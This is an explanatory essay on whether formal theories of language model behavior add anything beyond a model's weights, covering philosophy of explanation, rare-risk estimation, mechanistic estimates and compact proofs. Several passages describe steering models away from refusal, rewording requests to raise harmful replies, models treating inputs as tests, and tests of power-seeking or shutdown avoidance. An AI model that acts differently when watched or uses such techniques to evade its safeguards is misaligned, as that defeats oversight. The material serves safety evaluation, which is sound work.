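Neuroscientists often have to settle for a plausible mapping. Researchers who have a network's weights can also test a mapping by changing the part in question, so on Kaplan and Craver's position, theorists of language models have less excuse for omitting one. But the full list of weights isn't necessarily the best explanation. Craver denies that more details are always better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, and acknowledges that an ideally complete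 explanation would often be very unwieldy.

In 2020, Craver and Kaplan argued that more relevant details make an explanation better, and that which details are relevant depends on the phenomenon being explained. In the five-unit network, the exact weight from B to C is irrelevant to when the output unit switches on, so an explanation of the switching can leave it out. An explanation of how large a number the output unit receives does need that weight. So even the philosophers most committed to mechanistic explanation can't say which weights an explanation should include until someone specifies what it should explain.

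In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Daniel Weiskopf rejects the mapping requirement and defends models whose parts don't match parts of the brain. In one model of how people recognize objects, special links make cells that represent features of the same object fire in time with each other. The modelers assume that signals cross these links at infinite speed, which they know is false. Another model, of how people understand sentences, contains a limited supply of "activation". This stands for a set of resources, including the chemistry of nerve signals and the connections between regions, rather than any single thing in the brain. The number γ could be the same kind of summary, covering many parts of the network.

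In a later paper, *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf replies to the charge that psychological models are only unfinished sketches of brain mechanisms. An explanation of how a system does something need not also explain everything it cites. People can explain a broken window by citing the stone that hit it, without tracing the stone's history back to the Big Bang.

Weiskopf still needs a way to tell a real psychological quantity from an invented one. He borrows the philosopher John Campbell's idea of a control variable. The values of a control variable correspond in a natural way to outcomes, changing it makes a large difference, the difference is mostly specific to the outcome of interest, and there is some systematic way to change it. Weiskopf's main example is Alan Baddeley's theory that people hold words in mind in a short-term store for sounds. People find similar-sounding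 words such as "man, cat, map, cab, can" harder to remember in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", but similarity in meaning makes no difference. Experimenters can therefore use similar-sounding words to disturb this store selectively without knowing where it is in the brain.

This test works well on networks. The number of examples in a prompt is easy to change and, as the S-shaped curve shows, makes a large difference. Showing that the effect is specific would take a further check, for instance that examples of a narcissist's answers don't affect the model's arithmetic. A single weight is usually a poor means of control, because changing one of eight billion typically has little effect on any given answer, and any effect spreads to other behavior.

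Weiskopf's position has less support when the mechanism is fully known. One of his reasons for starting from psychology is that researchers can't read the mind's organization off the brain, and this is less of an obstacle when every connection is recorded. His main claim still holds, because a system can contain several causal patterns at once, and a complete record of one level doesn't make the patterns at other levels unreal.

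Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, also rejects the view that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic. Ross discusses nerve cells that differ in chemistry but start firing in the same way. Mathematicians can reduce detailed equations for many such cells to one simple equation, and the reduction shows why the differences don't matter. Complete knowledge of the mechanism would help this kind of explanation, since the reduction starts from the detailed equations. Deriving Bigelow and colleagues' equation from Llama's weights would be much stronger evidence that it explains something than a good fit would be.

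### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to sort these questions by proposing three levels at which researchers can study any information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* illustrates the levels with bird flight: aerodynamics defines the problem, each species has its own patterns of flapping and soaring, and muscles, bones and feathers produce those patterns.

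The paper's best example of the computational level comes from 2024 work by McCoy and colleagues. Because pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, they reasoned that it should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this ought not to matter. They found that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

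Those percentages come from an old model, but the order of the reasoning still matters. The researchers predicted the pattern from the training objective, then designed tasks to expose it. As with the verb test on GPT-2, the comparison came from a theory, not from the weights.

Theories at the computational level can also be useful where they fail to match the model. Probability theory requires that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 1. Zhu and Griffiths found in 2024 that GPT-4's stated probabilities break rules of this kind in systematic ways, much as people's do. They used probability theory as a standard, not as a description of GPT-4, so these mismatches don't count against the theory. Each one pointed to something that needed an explanation at another level.

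At the algorithmic level, researchers can learn about a model from its characteristic mistakes. Models that accept images sometimes report a red circle when the image contains a red square and a blue circle. People make the same error when they have to take in several objects at once, which suggests that the models also process objects in parallel and mix up their features.

The weights belong to the implementation level, but knowing them doesn't give a full account of even that level. Researchers still have to find out which parts of the network produce a behavior, for example by activation patching, in which they replace the activity at one place in the network and see whether the output changes. The paper also acknowledges that neural networks blur the boundaries between levels. The levels are still a good check on a theory, because a theorist who can't place a claim at any of them probably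 hasn't decided what the claim is about.

### What a theorist learns by writing the equation down

A formal theory can also show its author what the theory assumes, which the weights can't do. In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, Guest and Martin give the example of a shop that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. Many people feel that two pizzas must be more than one, although they know the formula for the area of a circle. Calculating the areas shows that the single pizza is larger. It has an area of π × 9², or about 254 square inches, while the two smaller pizzas have a combined area of 2 × π × 6², or about 226.

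Guest and Martin conclude that people can agree on a theory in words while holding different versions of it. They recommend describing the theory in words, then specifying it in mathematics, then writing a program that runs it. Each step can expose a choice that the previous one left open. When they wrote their own program, they noticed that their formula could not handle an order with pizzas of different sizes, so they changed the formula.

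The persona theory contains a hidden choice of this kind. Saying that examples and activation steering both push a model toward a persona doesn't settle how they combine. Steering might add a fixed amount to the log-odds, as in the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, or it might make each example count for more. In the invented example with b at −4, γ at 0.8 and α at 0.5, steering worth +2 moved the 50 percent point from 25 examples to about 6. Steering that doubled γ instead would do the same.

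The two versions make different predictions elsewhere. With no examples in the prompt, the additive version gives a 12 percent chance of the persona's answer, while the doubling version leaves it at 2 percent because there is no evidence to double. With 25 examples, the additive version gives 88 percent and the doubling version gives 98 percent. The researcher may not have noticed that there were two theories until they had to choose between addition and multiplication to write the equation.

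Someone with the weights can find out which version is right by steering the model with an empty prompt. But they can't learn from the weights that the researcher's sentence was ambiguous, because the ambiguity is in the sentence. This is good evidence that a formal theory adds something for people who already hold a verbal one. It is less persuasive against someone who has no theory and only runs the model, though Epstein would reply that this person also has a theory but hasn't written it down.

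A drawback of formalizing is that a program also contains choices that nobody means as claims about the world. Weiskopf gives the example of a simulation of vision written in the programming language LISP, whose author isn't suggesting that the brain runs LISP. A theorist should therefore mark which parts of the equation are claims. Including α because later examples carry less evidence makes a claim that someone can test, whereas including it because fewer examples than expected were needed to fit the curve only adjusts the fit.

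### Writing the purpose down

Parker's account of adequacy suggests a short procedure for anyone who has a formal theory or has to review one. Before looking at how well the theory fits, write down four things:

1. The question, in a form that has an answer. "Understand personas" won't do. It helps to name a decision that would change with the answer.
2. The range of inputs and models that the answer has to cover, including any models that don't exist yet.
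3. The error that the user can tolerate, in the units of the decision.
4. The user, with the time, computing power and access to weights that this person has.

Then ask whether the theory or the weights would serve that user better. A reviewer whose author has stated no purpose can write the four lines on the author's behalf and ask whether they are right. Here are three questions about personas, the first of which comes from a bug report:

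| Question | Inputs and models | Tolerated error | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give the persona's answer to this prompt? | One prompt, one model | None | An engineer with the weights |
| How much steering cancels the effect of a given number of examples? | Prompts with up to 128 examples, one model | A few percentage points | An engineer who has to set the steering for prompts of any length |
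| Will our next model also change its answers suddenly as examples accumulate? | Many prompts, a model not yet trained | Only the shape of the curve matters | A team that writes safety tests before training ends |

The weights are more useful than the equation for the bug report. The engineer can run the prompt and read off the probability, whereas the equation has no term for the wording of a question and gives the same probability for every statement that belongs to the persona. The redundancy objection fully applies to using the equation for this purpose.

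According to the equation, steering cancels the examples when a·m equals −γ·N^(1−α). With the invented numbers, cancelling 25 examples takes an a·m of −4 and cancelling 100 takes −8, so four times as many examples require only twice as much steering. The engineer could get the same information from the weights by running the model at many lengths and strengths and storing the results in a table. Fitting the equation requires some of those runs anyway. The equation is worth having if its errors stay within a few percentage points across the whole range, including strengths at which nobody ran the model; otherwise, the engineer should use the table.

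The team with the untrained model has no weights to run. The weights of its current model show that this model changes suddenly, but that is evidence about only one network. The equation predicts that the next model's log-odds will grow smoothly with the number of examples, so its probabilities will follow an S-shaped curve, though it can't supply the new values of b, γ and α. The team should rely on that prediction only if someone has already tested the equation on several models that weren't used to develop it.

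## What the weights alone can tell you, and at what cost

An engineer can check a bug report by running the model once. Estimating how often the bug occurs takes many runs, and no number of runs can show that it never occurs. Because the computation needed depends on the question, a theory should be compared with what we can learn about that question from the weights using a feasible amount of computation.

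### From one run to many

One forward pass can give the exact probability of a particular reply, as well as the probabilities for the next token. The software feeds the prompt and the reply through the network together and multiplies the probabilities of the reply's tokens.

Many other questions cover a whole range of runs:

- How often does the model give dangerous medical advice?
- Under what conditions does it do so?
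- Is it true that it never does so, whatever the prompt?

Even for a single prompt, it is hard to calculate how often a model will give a dangerous reply. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the dangerous replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens, so nobody can go through them all. The weights determine the sum, but people usually estimate it by sampling replies and counting the dangerous ones.

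If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p runs. A behavior that occurs once in a million conversations therefore takes about three million runs, and one million runs would miss it 37 percent of the time. Measuring its rate to within about 10 percent takes around 100 sightings, or about 100 million runs.

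By the same arithmetic, three million runs in which the behavior never appears justify 95 percent confidence that its rate is below one in a million, but only a proof could show that the rate is zero.

A large company can do three million runs. But language models receive billions of queries a day, so a behavior that occurs once in a billion queries occurs daily. Finding it by sampling would take about three billion runs. Recent models also often treat their input as a possible test, so test runs may not represent ordinary use.

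### Making rare replies less rare

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single run can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any of the tricks that people use to get around a model's training. They recorded one reply to each request at temperature 0 and then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1. These are the results for four of the models:

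| Model | Requests with a harmful reply at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes matter more than usual because there are so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find a "harmful" reply to 63 percent of the requests even if every reply were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but some of the cases in the table are probably mistakes.

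Angell and colleagues then used the weights to reduce the number of samples needed for the count. They used activation steering to make the model less likely to refuse, and sampled replies from this altered model. Each harmful reply counted in proportion to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so a reply that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a reply. This method, called importance sampling, is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every reply that the original can, though a badly chosen steering vector makes the estimate noisy. It matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

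This supports the objector's case, because both probabilities come from the weights and the method needs no equation for the model's behavior. But the method does need some knowledge of how the model works, since the steering vector comes from earlier research that found a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal.

Even an accurate answer for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would reply harmfully about once in eight million tries. For the most dangerous rewording, the estimate was 28 percent. Directly sampling 10,000 replies can't confirm the smaller number, but even if it is a hundred times too low, the rewording makes a harmful reply more than 20,000 times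 as likely.

### Averages without runs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to answer "how often" questions without running the network. It aims to produce a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of a network's average behavior computed from its weights instead of from sampled runs. One reason is that a very capable system may not fall for tests designed to tempt it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a much simpler network than a language model. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, takes a list of n numbers, where n is the network's width. Each layer multiplies the list by an n-by-n table of weights and then replaces every negative number with zero. The weights are random because the network is untrained, and the inputs are independent draws from a Gaussian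 distribution, or bell curve, with average 0 and variance 1. The average is taken over all such inputs for one particular network.

The method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of all the inputs through the network in place of any single input:

1. The algorithm describes the inputs by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve, so they start at zero.
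2. It works out what each table of weights does to the summary. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A covariance uses the weights twice, and a third-order cumulant uses them three times.
3. It works out what replacing negatives with zero does to the summary. This generally has no exact short formula, so the algorithm approximates the operation by a series of polynomials, called a Hermite expansion, and drops the later terms.
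4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer. After the last table of weights, the first-order cumulants are the estimate.

A made-up network with two inputs, A and B, shows how to calculate an average output from the weights. Suppose the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Unit C receives 0.6·A + 0.8·B and unit D receives 0.8·A − 0.6·B. Both sums have average 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0. Each unit replaces negative values with zero, which makes its average 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If the network's output is 1.5·C − 0.5·D, its average is also about 0.399. This calculation requires no runs of the network, while sampling would take about 8,500 runs to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.01.

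The approximation produces an error in the next layer. Suppose the network also replaces negative outputs with zero. The output no longer follows a bell curve, but an algorithm that tracks only averages and variances must assume it does. It therefore estimates the average as 0.60, when the true value is 0.51. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of nearly independent terms, and the distribution of such a sum is close to a bell curve, so the assumption causes much less error. Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects much of what remains. Wu and colleagues find that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where K is the highest order the algorithm tracks.

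The saving in computation also depends on the width n. One run takes about n² multiplications per layer, and a mean squared error of ε² requires about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes about n²/ε² multiplications. The best version of cumulant propagation stores the higher-order cumulants in a compact form and takes about n/ε², n times fewer. Wu and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors, ignoring constant factors.

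The experiments used networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, and obtained the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. Cumulant propagation beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. These budgets count arithmetic operations, and the current code compares less favorably when measured by running time.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that each output unit gave 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability that the input is above 3. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities as low as one in 570,000 to within 30 percent. Direct sampling with that many samples would nearly always produce no examples of an event that rare.

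Trained networks are much harder, because training gives the weights structure that the method doesn't look for. Real prompts also don't follow a bell curve, and nobody has a formula for their distribution. Wu and colleagues name both as open problems.

Depth also causes problems for cumulant propagation, which did worse than sampling on networks with 8 hidden layers when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC then ran a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, to find better methods for untrained networks. The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), describes an improved mechanistic method whose error was still about eight times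 that of a carefully structured form of sampling.

The organizers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, with width 1,024 and 16 layers, to make cumulant methods more competitive. While that phase was still open, the one-person team 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that it ranked about tenth with a cumulant method. For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each more complicated than an MLP layer.

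### What ARC's conjecture would give the objector

ARC conjectures that for any procedure that estimates a network's average behavior, there is a mechanistic procedure that does at least as well, provided it can use the history of how training set the weights. Wu and colleagues point out that, if this is true, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths of different strategies, without having the networks play.

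If ARC is right, the objector's case is much stronger. A formal theory that predicts how often a model does something is one way to estimate an average, so a calculation from the weights could match it using no more compute.

But that calculation might exist without anyone being able to find it. It may also need the training history, which the full specification of a finished model doesn't include. Cumulant propagation is fast because it replaces the full distribution of the activations with a limited set of statistics. This replacement is justified only by Wu and colleagues' theory of wide random networks, in which the rest of the distribution hardly matters. Their theory concerns activations, not replies, so it doesn't compete with an equation like that of Bigelow and colleagues. Still, without such a theory, someone who had the weights of a random MLP would have to go back to sampling.

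### Networks with a few hundred weights

Even tiny trained networks are difficult to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained to perform a simple task. ARC counts an analysis as an explanation only if it leads to a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. That estimate should be at least as close as sampling would get with the same computation. ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits.

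ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 weights and handles lists of two, so it only has to pick the smaller number. It is wrong about once in 13,000 lists.

ARC derived that error rate from the weights. The network's choice depends on whether a₀·x₀ − a₁·x₁ is positive, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers in the list. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that keeps the choice correct. In the other two, the network is reliable only if the coefficients are almost equal, and they are equal to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when x₀ and x₁ are very close, which happens in about one of every 2π × 2,048 lists, or roughly one in 13,000. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs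 to estimate the error rate as accurately.

The next network has 32 weights, handles lists of three and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC had to use approximate symmetries in the weights to keep the number of cases manageable. Its estimate is about as efficient as sampling, and ARC considers this network more or less fully understood.

The researchers could not fully explain a network with 432 weights and 16 hidden units, which takes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. They worked out what five of the units do. For example, one approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another compares the latest number with the largest so far. This was enough for them to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network are too densely connected to analyze in the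 same way, and small errors in the approximations add up. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

People who took up ARC's challenge have since described more of the network. One found a short formula that closely fits the activity of part of the network, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far. None of them has yet estimated the network's accuracy from its weights.

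The 432-weight network supports the objection only in part. Running it a million times takes little compute, so its owner can easily measure its accuracy, and a theory that only predicted the accuracy would be worthless. But even specialists who have studied all 432 weights at length cannot explain why the accuracy is 95.3 percent instead of 99.

### Having a language model read the weights

One possible objection is that people are bad at reading lists of numbers, but AI systems will do it for us. Ahmed (2026) tested this in November 2026 in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, and summarizes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play, given only the weights and a description of the inputs. GPT-6 Astra also raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9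 to 48.1 percent by editing 0.016 percent of that model's weights.

Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 weights per network. Claude had to work out what kind of images each network had learned to classify, with no tools and no way to run the networks.

Claude did well at local arithmetic. Ahmed had stopped training one network after three updates, and Claude inferred from statistics stored with the weights that there had been about three. It also identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It found a pattern in the last layer's weights that separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes.

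Ahmed then reordered the network's outputs without changing its accuracy. Claude found the vehicle group at its new positions but named the classes as if they were still in the standard order. It was wrong about all nine pairs that it interpreted, and mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. In another test, the network classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs and labeled the output for trees "frog".

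Ahmed concludes that Claude combined real calculations with memories of famous datasets, and he found no sign that it followed the computation from input to output. His evidence is limited because he tested one model and ran most conditions once. Nobody could be expected to trace 125,000 weights by hand in one reply, and Claude might do far better with a computer. Ahmed also mentions Weight Oracles, language models with special training and outside computation, which simulated small transformers with up to 99 percent accuracy. But simulating a network is another way of running it, so finding out how often the network does something would take as much computation as before.

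The reordered network is a useful check on any claim to have read a behavior from the weights. Someone may answer correctly about a familiar network by relying on general knowledge of such networks. That knowledge is itself a rough theory, and it is wrong about the reordered network.

### Forecasting what nobody can afford to sample

A developer who has tested a model on 1,000 prompts of some kind and seen no dangerous replies may want to know, before releasing it, whether any of the next 100,000 such prompts will produce one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal theory for this situation.

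They start from the fact that a prompt that produced a safe reply still had some probability of producing a dangerous one. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. The formula for its highest values comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, which gives a straight line:

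log(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the score back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The line has a simple consequence for p. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a p of 10^−6 and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a p of 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt is then:

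| Number of prompts | Exponent of p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen only safe replies.

Jones and colleagues tested the formula on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 prompts that asked for instructions. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average factor of about 250. It was also too low 72 percent of the time, against 34 percent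 for the Gumbel formula. Low forecasts are more dangerous because they make a developer feel safe.

The formula did better at estimating how common dangerous prompts are. Its estimates of the share of prompts above a chosen probability were off by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of at least 2,000. In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, the formula's estimates of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

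The forecasting method was less reliable for one practical decision. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap model that writes many test prompts and an expensive one that writes fewer. It picked the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often. Its forecasts in that task also tended to be too high, and more so the further ahead they reached.

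Some of these failures come from fitting a line to only ten points, so that a few unusual prompts in the test set can tilt it. Others could arise in use, because the forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but people who want dangerous information change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking a longer forecast would have taken too much computation. Most of their tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which a single forward pass can compute, instead of the probability of any dangerous reply.

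Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply, rather than relying on a stand-in. They fitted their forecasts to 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent well. This was an easier test, since the second group was only about twice as large as the first and probably contained other wordings of the same requests.

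The Gumbel formula is the clearest case so far of a theory that adds something to the weights. With two fitted numbers, it lets the developer answer a question that would take too much sampling to answer directly. The objector is right that the weights already determine the elicitation probability of every future prompt, but before release the developer doesn't have those prompts, and couldn't measure each of the billions anyway.

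The theory can't replace the weights either, because the scores it is fitted to come from running the model. Its mathematics isn't specific to language models and also describes the highest floods on a river. A developer who learns from it that one prompt in 100,000 will be dangerous still doesn't know which prompts are dangerous or why they work.

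## Measuring how much a theory compresses

Theorists often defend their equations as compressions of a model's behavior. For example, a developer who uses the Gumbel formula replaces many runs with two fitted numbers. This defense means little unless theorists specify whether the equation saves storage or computation, and how much accuracy it loses.

### Bits for the theory and bits for its mistakes

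In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a way to measure compression, called minimum description length. It measures the length of a message that states a theory and then lists the corrections needed to reconstruct a set of data exactly. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions at temperature 0, and half of the answers were yes. Without a theory, each answer takes one bit, so a message listing them all is 1,000 bits long. Now suppose a theory predicts 90 percent of the answers correctly and has four adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p, which is 0.152 bits for each of the 900 correct predictions and 3.32 bits for each of the 100 mistakes, or 469 bits in all. The four numbers add 64 bits, so the message is now 533 bits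 long.

| Description of the 1,000 answers | Bits for the theory | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Four numbers, 90% accurate | 64 | 469 | 533 |
| Forty numbers, 100% accurate | 640 | 0 | 640 |
| Weights that the receiver already has | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A theory with forty numbers and no mistakes compresses the data less than one with four numbers and 100 mistakes. The measure therefore penalizes the extra parameters, or epicycles, that critics of neural networks complain about. A fifth number would add 16 bits, so it would have to raise the accuracy from 90 percent to about 90.5 percent to offset them. A strict count would also include the equation, since the receiver needs it to use the four numbers.

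How much a theory saves also depends on the baseline. If the model had answered no 90 percent of the time, someone who always predicted no would also be right 90 percent of the time, without knowing anything about when the model says yes. A theory would then have to improve on a fair baseline of about 469 bits. Reviewers should ask what a theory saves over the simplest guess, because 90 percent accuracy can represent a large saving or none.

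### What the theory saves if the weights are free

The last row of the table supports the objector. The weights are already on the disk, so nobody has to send them, and anyone who has them can regenerate all 1,000 answers without corrections. If the weights did have to be sent, Llama-3.1-8B's would come to about 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, and sending them would take fewer bits than sending the theory only after about 270 billion answers.

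An equation's small number of parameters doesn't by itself justify it to someone who has the weights, because they need no additional bits to specify the model's behavior, and the equation takes 533. The equation can still save computation, since Llama performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token and a one-line equation takes about ten. It can also make the model easier to think about, because a person can keep four numbers in mind but not eight billion.

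Human attention is hard to measure, but researchers can count operations. They could therefore score a theory fairly by taking the weights as given and measuring how much computation the theory saves on a stated question and how much accuracy it loses.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made the clearest measurement of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network started from a different random seed. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible lists.

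The team then wrote programs that use a network's weights to calculate a lower bound on its accuracy. A record of the calculation, plus an argument that the program never overstates the accuracy, is a mathematical proof of that bound. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. The simplest program runs the network on every list, which needs no theory and gives the exact accuracy.

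To write shorter proofs, the team had to work out how the networks find the largest number. Each number in the list gets a share of influence on the output, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4 relative to the others. The network then copies whichever number has the most influence, and the order of the list hardly matters.

The cubic proof uses part of this theory. For these networks, the network succeeds on a list of four different numbers if it succeeds on all the simpler lists built from the largest number, the last number and one of the others. The program can therefore check combinations of three numbers instead of four, assuming the worst case for their order. The sub-cubic proof uses more of the theory and checks combinations of at most two numbers, but it has to assume the worst case for how the separate parts of the network combine.

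| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 141 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 0.702 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and gives up less than 5 percentage points. Cutting the operations by another factor of 16 gives up 25 more points. Gross and colleagues also counted how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of the 64 possible outputs on each list. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000.

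Testing 10,000 random lists would show how accurate these networks are to within a fraction of a percent, so nobody needs a theory to learn that, as with the 432-weight network in AlgZoo. The team chose lists of four numbers because brute force would have been infeasible with longer ones. Lists of ten would mean 69 billion times as many cases to check, but by the team's formula the cubic proof would need only about six times as much computation. The theory becomes valuable when someone needs a guarantee and can't check every case.

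### Why unexplained noise ruins a guarantee

A trained network never follows a simple theory exactly. Many small effects remain that nobody can explain, and researchers call them noise. A proof must cover the worst case for anything left uncalculated, so it has to hold even if all these effects push toward a wrong answer.

Suppose a network's output includes 100 unexplained contributions, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will typically be about 0.1 in size, but it could be as large as 1. With 10,000 contributions, the typical size is 1 and the maximum is 100. The gap widens as networks grow, and the only obvious way to show that the contributions cancel is to calculate them, which requires the computation the theory was meant to avoid.

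Gross and colleagues ran into this in the part of the network that assigns influence, where the product of four tables of numbers determines the shares. One simple pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. But when the team simplified each table separately, to avoid multiplying them out, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. That allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

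Knowing more about the network can tighten a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose a program must find the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can look at only two variables at a time. If it minimizes f and g separately, it may pick a different y for each, which cannot happen in the network. If the researchers know that g depends mostly on y, they can move g's average over z into the first term, so that most of g uses the same y as f. This adjustment raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

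Among proofs of the same type, networks that matched the theory more closely tended to get better guarantees. But a weak guarantee could mean either that the theory is wrong or that it is nearly right but nobody can tightly bound the network's noise.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a good theory with a weak guarantee. The team studied networks that add numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours. In their theory, each unit in the middle layer computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the network adds the areas to approximate an integral. When they checked every input of their main network, the approximation was off by only 3 to 5 percent. Without checking every input, the lowest upper bound they could prove on the error was 48 to 70 percent, because they had no quick way to calculate how gaps and overlaps between the rectangles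 cancel out.

### Compact proofs since 2024

In one case, compact proofs helped researchers choose between theories. Two groups had published different explanations of how small networks learn to combine reorderings of a set of objects, such as two shuffles of five cards. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to use each explanation, and a new one of their own, to prove how accurate the networks are. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations. Their own, which describes structure that both groups had missed, guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, although the proof runs only three times faster than brute force.

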